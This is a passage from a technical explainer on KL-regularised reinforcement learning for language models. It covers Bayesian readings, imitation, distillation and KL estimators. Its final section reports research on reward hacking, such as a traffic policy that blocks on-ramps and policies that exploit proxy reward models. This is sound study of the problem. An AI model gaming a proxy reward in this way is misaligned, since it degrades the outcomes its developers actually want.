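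π\*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · E₀[exp(r/β) | s, a] / E₀[exp(r/β) | s].

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, and E₀ averages over all the ways the reference policy might finish the text. Suppose the first two responses in the example begin with the same word and the third begins with another. The reference policy chooses the shared word 90% of the time. The average of exp(r) is 2.15 before the first word is chosen and 1.57 after the shared word is chosen, so the target probability of the shared word is 0.9 × 1.57/2.15, or 66%. This matches the sum of the first two responses' target probabilities in the table, 0.28 and 0.38. The hard part in practice is estimating those averages from an unfinished text.

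The choice of target depends somewhat more on the method than Korbak, Perez and Buckley suggest. Standard language models give every text a nonzero probability. If the target gives text with swearing a probability of exactly zero, the reverse KL from any such model to the target is infinite. Dymetman analyses this problem for pass-or-fail rewards in general. Reverse-KL fine-tuning therefore cannot use a strict ban directly as its target, although rejection sampling can.

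Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, took the equivalence as a reason to skip fine-tuning. They wanted to improve agents built on models such as GPT-5.1, whose weights outsiders cannot change. Their method runs 15 copies of an agent on the same task. At set points it scores each copy's current state and draws a new group of 15 in proportion to the scores, so high-scoring copies tend to be duplicated and low-scoring ones dropped. In theory, the correct score depends on log E₀[exp(r/β) | s], the same look-ahead as in guided decoding, except that r is now the reward still to come. With exact scores, the distribution of the weighted copies would approach the posterior as the number of copies grew. Hwang and colleagues estimated the scores with a small open model trained on the agent's earlier runs.

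The method was tested on simulated online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting (TextCraft). The scores below are average rewards. For the two methods with 15 runs, only the run with the highest reward is counted.

| Task | Model | One run | Best of 15 separate runs | Best of 15 with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
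| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from having 15 attempts. Resampling adds to it in five cases out of six. In the sixth, Hwang and colleagues think GPT-5.1's runs were already so good that the scores could not reliably separate them, and resampling removed some that would have succeeded. On SciWorld they also compared resampling with GRPO, a common KL-regularised algorithm that, unlike resampling, changes the model's weights. Starting from the same small model, resampling outperformed GRPO once it had 25 copies.

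Picking the highest-reward run differs from sampling from the posterior, which would sometimes return a mediocre run. The experiments therefore show that the Bayesian view can guide a search for good runs, but they don't test how closely the method approximates the posterior.

### Evidence of what?

We can turn any reward with an upper limit into a "likelihood" by subtracting its maximum, so we can't infer anything about the reward from the existence of a Bayesian reading. For the reading to be more than a formality, O = 1 should be an event that somebody could in principle observe.

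If r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then exp(r) is that probability, and π\* is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) recommend that developers design rewards this way, by asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward.

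Reward models fitted to human comparisons can have a similar meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater chooses between two responses with odds of exp(r(y₁)) to exp(r(y₂)). If we sample one of the two responses from the reference policy, have a rater choose between them independently, and keep only the cases where the two choices match, the odds in those cases equal the target's odds at β = 1. In the worked example, the reference policy's odds are 3 to 1 for the second response over the third, and the rater's are 2.7 to 1 for the third over the second, so the second is slightly more likely under the target.

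The coefficient β complicates the Bayesian interpretation. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, which is equivalent to receiving the same verdict from two independent raters. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, equivalent to ten such raters. But all ten verdicts come from a single reward model, so treating them as independent counts the same evidence ten times.

Repeated training can do this even when β stays fixed. If the target at β = 1, (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), becomes the new reference policy and we train again with the same reward, the new target is (0.07, 0.27, 0.66). A single run at β = 0.5 from the original reference policy has the same target. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes successive stages of training as Bayesian updates, where the posterior from one stage becomes the prior for the next. That works well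 when each stage brings new evidence, but not when a stage reuses evidence from an earlier one.

In Bayesian inference, the strength of the evidence also shouldn't depend on the conclusion one wants. Dymetman calculates the β needed for 90% of a model's answers to pass a checker. If the reference policy passes 10% of the time, β is 0.23, and if it passes half the time, β is 0.45. A pass multiplies an answer's odds by 81 in the first case and by 9 in the second, although the checker is the same. If the checker's verdict were really the evidence, the checker's reliability would determine this factor. Dymetman concludes that β has no transparent meaning by itself and that the desired pass rate is easier to interpret. This is sensible advice, but it means choosing the posterior first and working back to the likelihood, so the target distribution is still valid but no longer represents something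 we learned from evidence.

The problem is worse with a learned reward, because exponentiation magnifies the reward's errors. Suppose the third response in the example deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 2. At β = 0.5, the target then gives this response a probability of 66% instead of the correct 3%. A Bayesian who doubted the reward model would average over many possible rewards, but maximising J means treating one estimate as certain. The constraint view addresses how a penalty limits the damage from such errors.

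*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises the popular version of control as inference and begins instead with Thompson sampling. That method maintains a posterior over how an unknown system works, draws one possibility from it and acts as if it were true. By contrast, KL-regularised reinforcement learning has a posterior over the learner's own responses and treats the reward as known. For a chatbot, the important unknown is what people want, and J contains no probability distribution over that.

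Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the reward model is only a proxy and that policies can exploit its mistakes. They note that annotators agreed with one another only 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, which makes it doubtful that there is a single set of preferences to learn. They also admit that their view gives little help in choosing training settings.

Another limit they mention is that the Bayesian view does not explain why expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀). The target distributions can show the same relationship. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving to the target raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this compares the targets for different values of β, whereas the regularity concerns a single run towards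 one target. The Bayesian view describes the distribution training would reach if it succeeded, so explaining how training gets there requires something more.

The same gap affects a stronger claim, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a fine-tuned model is still a predictor of text, now predicting under some condition, and has not become an agent that pursues reward. The distinction matters to them because developers could make a predictor safer by choosing its condition carefully, whereas an agent might keep pursuing its own objective whatever the condition. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and suggest that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make it true if the equivalence held in practice.

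The equivalence concerns only the probabilities of responses to the training prompts, so it cannot distinguish a predictor from an agent that gives the same responses with the same probabilities. The two would have the same J but could behave differently on other prompts. Korbak likewise separates the two claims and describes RLHF as conditioning only in the limit.

### When the environment involves chance

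When tools or other people bring in luck that the agent cannot control, the posterior no longer describes the best policy.

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble's expected reward is 1, so the policy that maximises J picks the sure reward and the gamble with probabilities proportional to e² and e¹. It therefore picks the sure reward about 2.7 times as often as the gamble.

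Conditioning on O = 1 gives a very different answer. The likelihood of each option is proportional to its average value of exp(r). For the sure reward this is e², or 7.4. For the gamble it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,204. The posterior odds are therefore about 298 to 1 in favour of the gamble. An agent that chose between the options with these odds would have a J of 0.33, compared with 1.62 for the best policy and 1.50 for the untrained reference.

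KL-regularised reinforcement learning averages the reward over random outcomes and then exponentiates, whereas conditioning exponentiates first, so one rare, large payoff dominates the average. The difference shrinks as β grows, and at β = 10 conditioning also favours the sure reward.

The posterior is correct as an inference. If we learn that a run was "optimal" in this sense, it very probably gambled and won, and the posterior probability that it won, given that it gambled, is 99.96%. But choosing to gamble does not change the true chance of winning, which is 10%. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the error as assuming that the next state, like the agent's actions, will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

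According to Levine, reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus (the case of a uniform reference policy) corresponds to exact inference in a deterministic environment, and to variational inference with a restricted set of candidates in a random one. Each candidate q is the distribution over trajectories that some policy produces in the real environment. The real transition probabilities appear in both q and the prior, so they cancel in the KL between the two, leaving the usual objective J.

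The identity J = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π\*) therefore still holds, with π\* now the posterior over whole trajectories, but the assumption that some policy can reach this target fails. In the gamble, β log Z is 7.01 and the highest possible J is 1.62, so even the best policy has a reverse KL of 5.39 to the posterior. A larger network would not help, because no policy can change the gamble's real odds.

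This matters for Agentic Monte Carlo, which is meant for agents whose tools may respond unpredictably. The paper's proof that the posterior is the optimal policy treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy. When the environment is random, the proof therefore establishes the optimum for an agent that could choose the environment's random outcomes, which is not the policy that GRPO is designed to learn.

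Hwang and colleagues partly avoid the problem with a shortcut in their implementation, which trains the scoring model to predict plain future reward instead of the logarithm of an average exponential. Before the outcome is known, a perfectly trained model would score the gamble at 1 and the sure reward at 2, which restores the odds of 2.7 to 1. But once the outcomes are known, resampling favours the winners, as does keeping only the best run. If 15 copies all gamble, there is a 79% chance that at least one wins. Gambling is then a good strategy in a simulator, where the losing copies cost nothing, but if the copies make real purchases, someone has to pay for the losses.

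## How the two objectives are related

Adversarial imitation brings the learner's occupancy measure closer to an expert's. KL-regularised reinforcement learning penalises the learner for departing from a reference policy in the states it visits. Reverse KL appears in both. For a chatbot that writes one response and stops, they are one method with two kinds of target if we treat the whole response as a single action. On longer tasks, the two divergences are different quantities and can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

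### The penalty compares whole trajectories

Take two policies in the same environment, the learner π and the reference π₀, and compare the probabilities they give to one trajectory. The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same for both, so they cancel in the ratio:

p_π(τ)/p₀(τ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ).

Now take the logarithm and average over the learner's own trajectories. The product becomes a sum, and each term becomes a KL between action distributions:

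KL(p_π ‖ p₀) = Σₜ E_π[ KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ)) ].

The right-hand side is the per-step KL penalty, so by the chain rule for KL, the penalty is exactly the reverse KL between distributions over whole trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove the same identity for a learner and an expert. Because of this identity, developers can compute the penalty without a model of the environment, using only the two policies' action probabilities along runs the learner has already made. The identity holds for the sum over steps, and dividing each run's total by its length gives a different quantity whenever lengths vary.

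The same cancellation occurs when the average is over the expert's trajectories, so behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL between trajectory distributions. Other f-divergences don't split into a sum over time steps in this way, because only a logarithm turns the product of per-step probabilities into a sum. For total variation, Ke and colleagues show that the distance between trajectory distributions is at most T times the average distance between action distributions in the states the learner visits.

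### What averaging over time discards

Adversarial imitation usually compares occupancy measures, because a classifier can judge single state-action pairs much more easily than whole runs. Ke and colleagues prove that this comparison can only make two policies look more alike. For every f-divergence,

D_f(trajectories) ≥ D_f(occupancy measures).

The reason is that we can sample from the occupancy measure by drawing a run, choosing one of its T steps at random and recording only the state and action at that step. This procedure is the same for both policies, so it can't add evidence about which policy produced the run. Formally, the occupancy of a state-action pair sums contributions from many trajectories, and by Jensen's inequality, merging these contributions never increases an f-divergence.

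For KL, the gap between the two sides has an exact form. Suppose we know which state-action pair came up in the random draw. The learner and the reference may still differ in the runs that the pair probably came from, and the gap is the KL between those two distributions over runs, averaged over the learner's pairs. The occupancy measure therefore discards when a pair occurred, what led to it and what followed. (Ke and colleagues state this formula for all f-divergences, but their last step works only for a logarithm.)

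We can also bound the occupancy KL from below. A state-action pair consists of a state and then an action, so the chain rule gives

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ₀) = KL between state occupancies + average KL per step.

The occupancy KL is therefore at least the average KL per step and at most T times that average. It reaches the lower limit when the learner's departures leave the state occupancy unchanged. It reaches the upper limit in the earlier two-room example, because the one choice that mattered can be inferred from any moment of the run.

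Matching occupancy measures also means matching trajectory distributions, so the two divergences disagree only about policies that fall short of the target.

### An error that cannot be undone

Suppose that a reference policy makes an irrecoverable error with probability 0.001 at each step, and the learner with probability 0.01. The KL at one step is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014,

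which looks negligible. But after 100 steps, the learner has erred in 63% of its runs and the reference in only 10%. The trajectory KL reflects this. The learner pays 0.014 at every step it reaches without having erred, and on average it reaches about 63 of them, so the total is 0.89.

The occupancy KL is 0.50. A whole run always shows whether the learner made an error, but a single moment from it may come before the error, so some of the evidence is lost.

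By comparison, a second learner slips just as often but recovers immediately, so its slips do no later harm. The reference also slips harmlessly, at its own rate of 0.001.

| Kind of slip | Average KL per step | Occupancy KL | Trajectory KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrecoverable | 0.009 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Harmless | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.41 |

The trajectory KL is higher for the harmless slips. The second learner makes decisions throughout the run, so each of the 100 steps adds 0.014 to its KL, whereas the first learner's KL stops growing after an irrecoverable error. The occupancy KL is 35 times higher for the irrecoverable errors, because they change where the learner spends its time.

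This gives a more precise version of an argument by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, who recommend penalising the divergence between occupancy measures. In one of their examples, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes is treated by a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. The two policies have similar action distributions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement. For any f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over time and scaled by any fixed increasing function, there is some environment where a policy beats the base policy on the penalised objective but does worse on the true reward. The proof does not show how often such penalties fail.

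Laidlaw and colleagues write the usual penalty as a discounted average over steps, which makes it look weaker than the sum, but within one environment a larger coefficient makes up the difference exactly. The summed KL penalty is an upper bound on the occupancy KL, so it cannot be small when the occupancy KL is large. However, no coefficient can change how heavily different departures are penalised relative to each other. In the table, a trajectory penalty strong enough to deter the irrecoverable errors penalises the harmless ones even more.

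An occupancy penalty is harder to compute because the ratio of two occupancy measures depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this ratio with a discriminator that distinguishes the learner's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Their penalty in effect adds adversarial imitation of the base policy to reward maximisation.

### Text, tokens and tools

If a language model answers a prompt once and the whole response is treated as a single action, each episode has one step. The occupancy of a prompt and response is then the probability of the prompt times π(y | x), which is also the probability of the trajectory. The two divergences are therefore equal, and Laidlaw and colleagues call them equivalent for chatbots in this sense.

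They are no longer equal when each token is an action. Pad all responses to the same length T. A state contains all the text so far, so a state and its next token at position k identify the first k tokens completely. Their occupancy is 1/T times the probability of those tokens, and the occupancy KL is an average over prefixes:

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ₀) = (1/T) Σₖ KL(first k tokens).

By the chain rule, the KL for the first k tokens is K₁ + … + Kₖ, where Kⱼ is the expected KL at position j. K₁ appears in every one of the T prefixes and K_T only in the last, so

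KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ₀) = Σₖ ((T − k + 1)/T) Kₖ,

while the trajectory KL is simply the sum of the Kₖ. In a 100-token response, a departure at the first token has weight 1 in the occupancy KL, a departure at the 51st has weight 0.5, and one at the last has weight 0.01. A token-level discriminator is in the position of a reader who sees each response cut off at a random point and must guess who wrote it. An unusual opening is always visible, but an unusual ending rarely is.

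This would matter if someone replaced the usual summed penalty with a token-level occupancy penalty. The summed penalty gives a departure from the reference policy the same weight at every token. Under the occupancy penalty, that weight would fall from β at the first token to β/T at the last, so a learner could optimise a flawed reward in its final tokens with almost no penalty.

When a model uses tools or has a conversation with several turns, its trajectories again depend on an environment. Given the same history, a search engine's output or a user's reply has the same probability under both policies, so that probability still cancels. The penalty should therefore include only the tokens the model writes. If an implementation also counts the tokens of a tool's output, it penalises the learner for predicting that output differently from the reference policy, which does not affect how the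 learner acts.

An interaction with several turns also can't be a single action, because the model must respond to what it receives between turns. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained models on such interactions. How they differ depends on what the state includes. If it is the full transcript, every state still has exactly one history, and the weights (T − k + 1)/T apply again, this time to every step of the interaction.

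The advantage of occupancy measures in the table then disappears. The state in that example recorded only whether the learner had ruined the run, so harmless errors did not change it. If it recorded the full history, the occupancy KL would be 0.52 for the irrecoverable errors and 0.71 for the harmless ones, the same ranking as under the trajectory KL. An occupancy penalty can single out lasting damage only if the state omits harmless errors. For an agent that works on a computer, this suggests comparing the condition in which it leaves files and accounts rather than the transcript of its actions.

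### From penalty to imitation

So far the comparison has concerned distance from a reference policy. An imitator wants to be close to an expert π_E, and a short derivation connects the two. Start from the reverse KL to the expert, then add and subtract log π₀:

KL(π ‖ π_E) = E_π[log π − log π_E]
= E_π[log π − log π₀] − E_π[log π_E − log π₀]
= KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[log(π_E/π₀)].

Minimising the left-hand side is the same as maximising E_π[log(π_E/π₀)] − KL(π ‖ π₀). This is the objective J(π) with β = 1 and the log ratio of expert to reference as its reward. Reverse-KL imitation is therefore a special case of KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

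Suppose the reference gives two possible responses with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the expert gives them equally often. The rewards are log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. A learner that maximised this reward alone would always give the second response. With the KL penalty at β = 1, the optimal learner gives each response with probability 0.5, as the expert does.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) uses this identity to explain on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each of the student's tokens. The teacher replaces the expert, and no discriminator is needed because the teacher's probabilities are available. The chain rule splits the log ratio into one reward per token, which is much more informative than a single score at the end. At β = 1, the reference cancels from the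 objective, so the choice of reference is arbitrary.

When only samples from the expert are available, a discriminator can supply the reward. A discriminator trained once to separate the expert's responses from the reference policy's has the ideal logit log(π_E/π₀). KL-regularised training on this frozen reward at β = 1 then reaches the expert in theory, without an adversarial loop. In practice, the discriminator's estimates become less reliable as the learner starts to produce different responses, because the only non-expert responses in its training data came from the reference policy.

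The derivation also works in reverse. Any reward equals β log(π\*/π₀) plus a constant, where π\* is the reward's target distribution, so KL-regularised reinforcement learning always imitates an "expert", π\*. But π\* may describe behaviour nobody has ever produced, so this result gives no reason to think that RLHF imitates people.

### Other values of β

With a frozen log-ratio reward and a general β, the target distribution is

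π₀ · (π_E/π₀)^(1/β) / Z, which is π_E^(1/β) · π₀^(1 − 1/β) / Z.

When β is above 1, the target lies between the reference and the expert. When β is below 1, the exponent on π₀ is negative, so the target lies beyond the expert, further from the reference. In the example with two responses, the target probability of the second response is 0.33 at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.8 at β = 0.5.

Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They trained copies of it by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, then used these copies as teachers for the original model, which was also the reference. At β = 1, the student closely matched its teacher in accuracy and answer length. At β above 1, the student's accuracy and answer length were between those of the original model and the teacher.

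At β = 0.8, the student outperformed its teacher, averaging 48.0% against 46.0% on four mathematics competitions and 62.1% against 61.2% on programming. A student at β = 1 averaged 46.5% on the mathematics competitions. At β = 0.67, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting errors in the log ratio by favouring tokens where the ratio was extremely high.

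The formula makes the result at β = 0.8 less surprising. If reinforcement learning had brought the teacher to the target for some reward and coefficient, multiplying the teacher's log ratio by 1/β would give the target for the same reward with a smaller coefficient. The student would then be trained towards the policy the teacher might have reached under a lighter penalty. Training the teacher for another 100 steps didn't have the same effect. It raised the teacher's mathematics average to only 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% in 50 steps.

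The choice of reference affects the objective when β differs from 1. This matters when the teacher is larger than the student, because the log ratio between a large model and a small one reflects every difference between them, including many unrelated to the skill the student is supposed to learn. Yang and colleagues got better results by using an earlier version of the teacher, instead of the student, as the reference. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further by using the log ratio between two other models as the reward, with a penalty that keeps the student near its own base model. The target is the base model's distribution multiplied by a power of the ratio, so the student learns the difference between the two models without having to resemble either.

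These formulas don't show whether the target is normalised for each token or over whole responses. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the target one token at a time, with a separate Z for each prefix. Yang and colleagues write theirs for whole responses and omit Z, but their training credits each token only with its own log ratio, so it also optimises towards the token-by-token target. The two targets are the same at β = 1 but can differ at other values, because a policy optimised over whole responses puts more probability on prefixes from which more reward is available.

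For example, suppose the expert and the reference each begin a two-token response with A half the time and B half the time. After A, they also give the second token the same probabilities. After B, the reference chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the expert chooses each with probability 0.5. At β = 0.5, the token-by-token target still begins with B half the time. The whole-response target begins with B 61% of the time, because the expert and the reference differ only in the choice that follows B.

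When the environment is random, a policy can still match the target at β = 1, because the target is then the trajectory distribution the expert achieved. At any other β, matching the target may require changing the odds of the environment's random outcomes, which a policy cannot do. In the gamble, for example, conditioning on success made a win almost certain.

### Frozen and refitted discriminators

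Adversarial imitation normally refits its discriminator to the current policy, so the reward is log(π_E/π) with the latest π. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses the same ratio, computed from a teacher's probabilities, and notes that treating it as a constant reward during an update gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL. If training also includes a penalty towards π₀, each small update therefore reduces

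KL(π ‖ π_E) + β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Collecting the terms gives (1 + β) KL(π ‖ g) plus a constant, where

g = π_E^(1/(1+β)) · π₀^(β/(1+β)) / Z.

This is a normalised geometric mean of the expert and the reference. It is also the frozen discriminator's target with β replaced by 1 + β. Since log(π_E/π) = log(π_E/π₀) − log(π/π₀), refitting the discriminator is equivalent to increasing the KL coefficient by 1. The table shows the target probability of the second response in the earlier example, which has probability 0.2 under the reference and 0.5 under the expert.

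| β | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.497 |

If the discriminator is refitted as the learner trains, lowering β moves the learner closer to the expert without overshooting. If the discriminator is frozen, only β = 1 recovers the expert, and the small coefficients common in language-model training would make the learner overshoot badly. At β = 0.01, the learner's target raises the ratio of expert to reference to the hundredth power. If the expert and reference are already similar, most of the estimated ratio may be noise, which is raised to the same power.

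These results assume perfect density ratios over whole responses. If the discriminator instead classifies single tokens in context, the imitation term becomes an occupancy KL while the penalty remains a trajectory KL, so the two no longer combine into a geometric mean.

### PARED, a method with both terms

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) combines a discriminator reward and a KL penalty in one objective. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the response's length. A logistic classifier separates the demonstrations from the learner's responses using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward is log D, and the KL penalty has coefficient β = 0.01.

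In the main experiments, GPT-5.1 stood in for the humans in the paper's title. It wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, were trained, and a third model compared their responses with those of their original versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, excluding ties. Supervised fine-tuning here is behaviour cloning on the demonstrations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the demonstrations over rejected responses.

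| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| PARED alone | 72.1 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then average of the two scores as reward | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

Adding PARED after fine-tuning improved both models. For Qwen, it also worked much better than directly rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness, which made the fine-tuned model worse. For Gemma, the direct reward worked much better than PARED, so the experiments don't establish that learning a reward from demonstrations works better than specifying one directly. PARED alone did better than fine-tuning when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, Qwen won 64.6% of comparisons after PARED and 57.9% after fine-tuning.

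Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, PARED won 85.8% of comparisons with the original model when the discriminator was refitted, but only 58.1% when it was frozen. With the frozen discriminator, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, it grew only to 648. By the end of training, the frozen discriminator nearly always scored the learner's responses as more expert-like than the expert's own.

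This is the kind of overshoot expected from a frozen target at a small β. A classifier could barely tell the fine-tuned model's outputs from the demonstrations, so the first discriminator had little to learn except small and possibly accidental differences. Freezing did less harm (67.0% against 72.1%) when training started from the original model, where the differences were larger. Once Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, freezing made almost no difference (83.7% against 84.6% after fine-tuning). Overshooting apparently required a feature that the learner could change a lot, and length was the easiest to change.

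However, the exact identities don't cover PARED. Its reward is log D instead of the log ratio, and half the weight in each refit goes to the initial data, so the discriminator is never fitted to the current policy alone. More importantly, the penalty is a reverse KL between distributions over whole responses, while the discriminator takes only eight features of each response as input.

Wiliński and colleagues note in an appendix that their method would match the distribution of the features if the classifier were unrestricted and the KL penalty were removed. The classifier they use is much simpler, and it does no better than chance exactly when the averages of the features, their squares and their pairwise products agree. A learner could match all these averages and still write very different text. Ke and colleagues' inequality rests on the same principle, that reducing responses to features,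 or runs to single time steps, can hide differences between two policies but cannot create any.

PARED did not always bring the learner closer to the expert, even on its own features. Wiliński and colleagues tracked a distance between the learner's and the expert's feature distributions during training. The distance fell from 0.065 to 0.020 when training started from the original Qwen model, but rose from 0.0075 to 0.024 when it started from the fine-tuned model. It also rose in the other two experiments that began with fine-tuning. The judge still preferred the resulting responses, so closer matching cannot explain PARED's gains after fine-tuning.

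## The KL penalty as a limit on reward hacking

On the constraint view, the target distribution need not mean anything. The reward is a measurable proxy for what the developers want, and they can trust it only for behaviour similar to the reference policy's. For example, a reward model may rank responses well when they resemble its training data but be badly wrong about text unlike any that raters saw.

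Training then optimises the policy for high scores, but some of the highest scores are mistaken. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator, where a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed tends to mean shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the proxy improves while the true reward gets worse.

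Some algebra shows why staying near the reference policy should help. Let e be the proxy's error, the proxy reward minus the true reward. Then

true gain = proxy gain − (E_π[e] − E₀[e]).

The bracket measures how far the learner has moved towards behaviour that the proxy overrates. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation s, the bracket is at most s√(2 KL(π ‖ π₀)). With s = 0.5 and a KL of 2, errors can account for at most 1 point of the proxy gain. This argument doesn't treat the reference policy as a prior or the reward as evidence. In a Bayesian reading, a small β would count the same evidence many times over, but that doesn't matter here because β only sets how far the learner may move from the reference policy.

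Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the idea in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early.

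Laidlaw and colleagues later used a similar design, with a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, and training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. They did not compare the penalty with early stopping, so their results do not contradict the earlier finding. They also found that a policy could hack the larger model with enough training, so 16.81 is also only a proxy score.

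### Which penalty does the code apply?

Training code estimates the KL from samples. For a sampled action y, let q = π₀(y)/π(y). Two estimators are common:

k1 = −log q and k3 = q − 1 − log q.

Both k1 and k3 average to KL(π ‖ π₀) over the learner's samples, because q averages to 1. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. If the reference picks each of two actions half the time and the learner picks them 60% and 40% of the time, k1 is 0.182 for the first action and −0.223 for the second, while k3 is 0.016 and 0.027. Both average 0.020.

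An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the average in two ways: it changes the estimator's value for each sample, and it changes how often each sample occurs. Differentiating the estimator as part of the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the consequences for each combination of estimator and placement. The third column below gives the penalty's gradient in the two-action example, as the learner's probability of the first action increases. A positive number means the penalty pushes the learner back towards 50%.

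| Estimator and place | Expected gradient | Example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended | 0.405 | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 0.417 | Stable |
| k3 in reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) minus KL(π₀ ‖ π) | −0.011 | Collapsed |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise but doesn't restrain the learner. With k3 in the reward, it pushes the learner slightly further from the reference. Because k3 is positive whether the learner overuses or underuses an action, subtracting it from the reward as a fixed penalty makes an underused action even less attractive. The penalty then grows roughly in proportion to π₀/π as the learner takes the action less often. This feedback may explain the collapses, which Shah and colleagues attribute more generally to bias and variance.

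The most important row is k3 in the loss, because popular implementations of GRPO use it. Its gradient is that of the forward KL, which is averaged over the reference policy's samples (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse"). The two directions barely differ when the learner is near the reference, as the example shows. Further away, they differ most where reward hacking is most likely. Suppose the learner moves half its probability to a nonsensical response that the reference gives once in a million samples. The reverse KL is about 6.2, but the forward KL is only 0.69. The forward KL would be the same if the reference gave the response once in a billion samples, because it depends almost entirely on how much probability the learner has taken away from the reference's usual responses.

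A forward KL penalty also changes the optimal policy, to βπ₀(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, the highest-reward response of the three used earlier to illustrate the target distribution has a probability of 48% instead of 34%.

In text generation, each token affects the KL at every later token, and a loss computed one token at a time ignores this effect. Tang and Munos note that using k3 in such a loss does not give even a partial gradient of a standard divergence between whole responses, because it averages token-level forward KLs over text sampled from the learner.

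When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on mathematics with a light KL penalty, the k3 estimator in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each level of KL. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the KL alone to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, but k3 in the loss did little. The divergence fell faster still when the gradient also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens.

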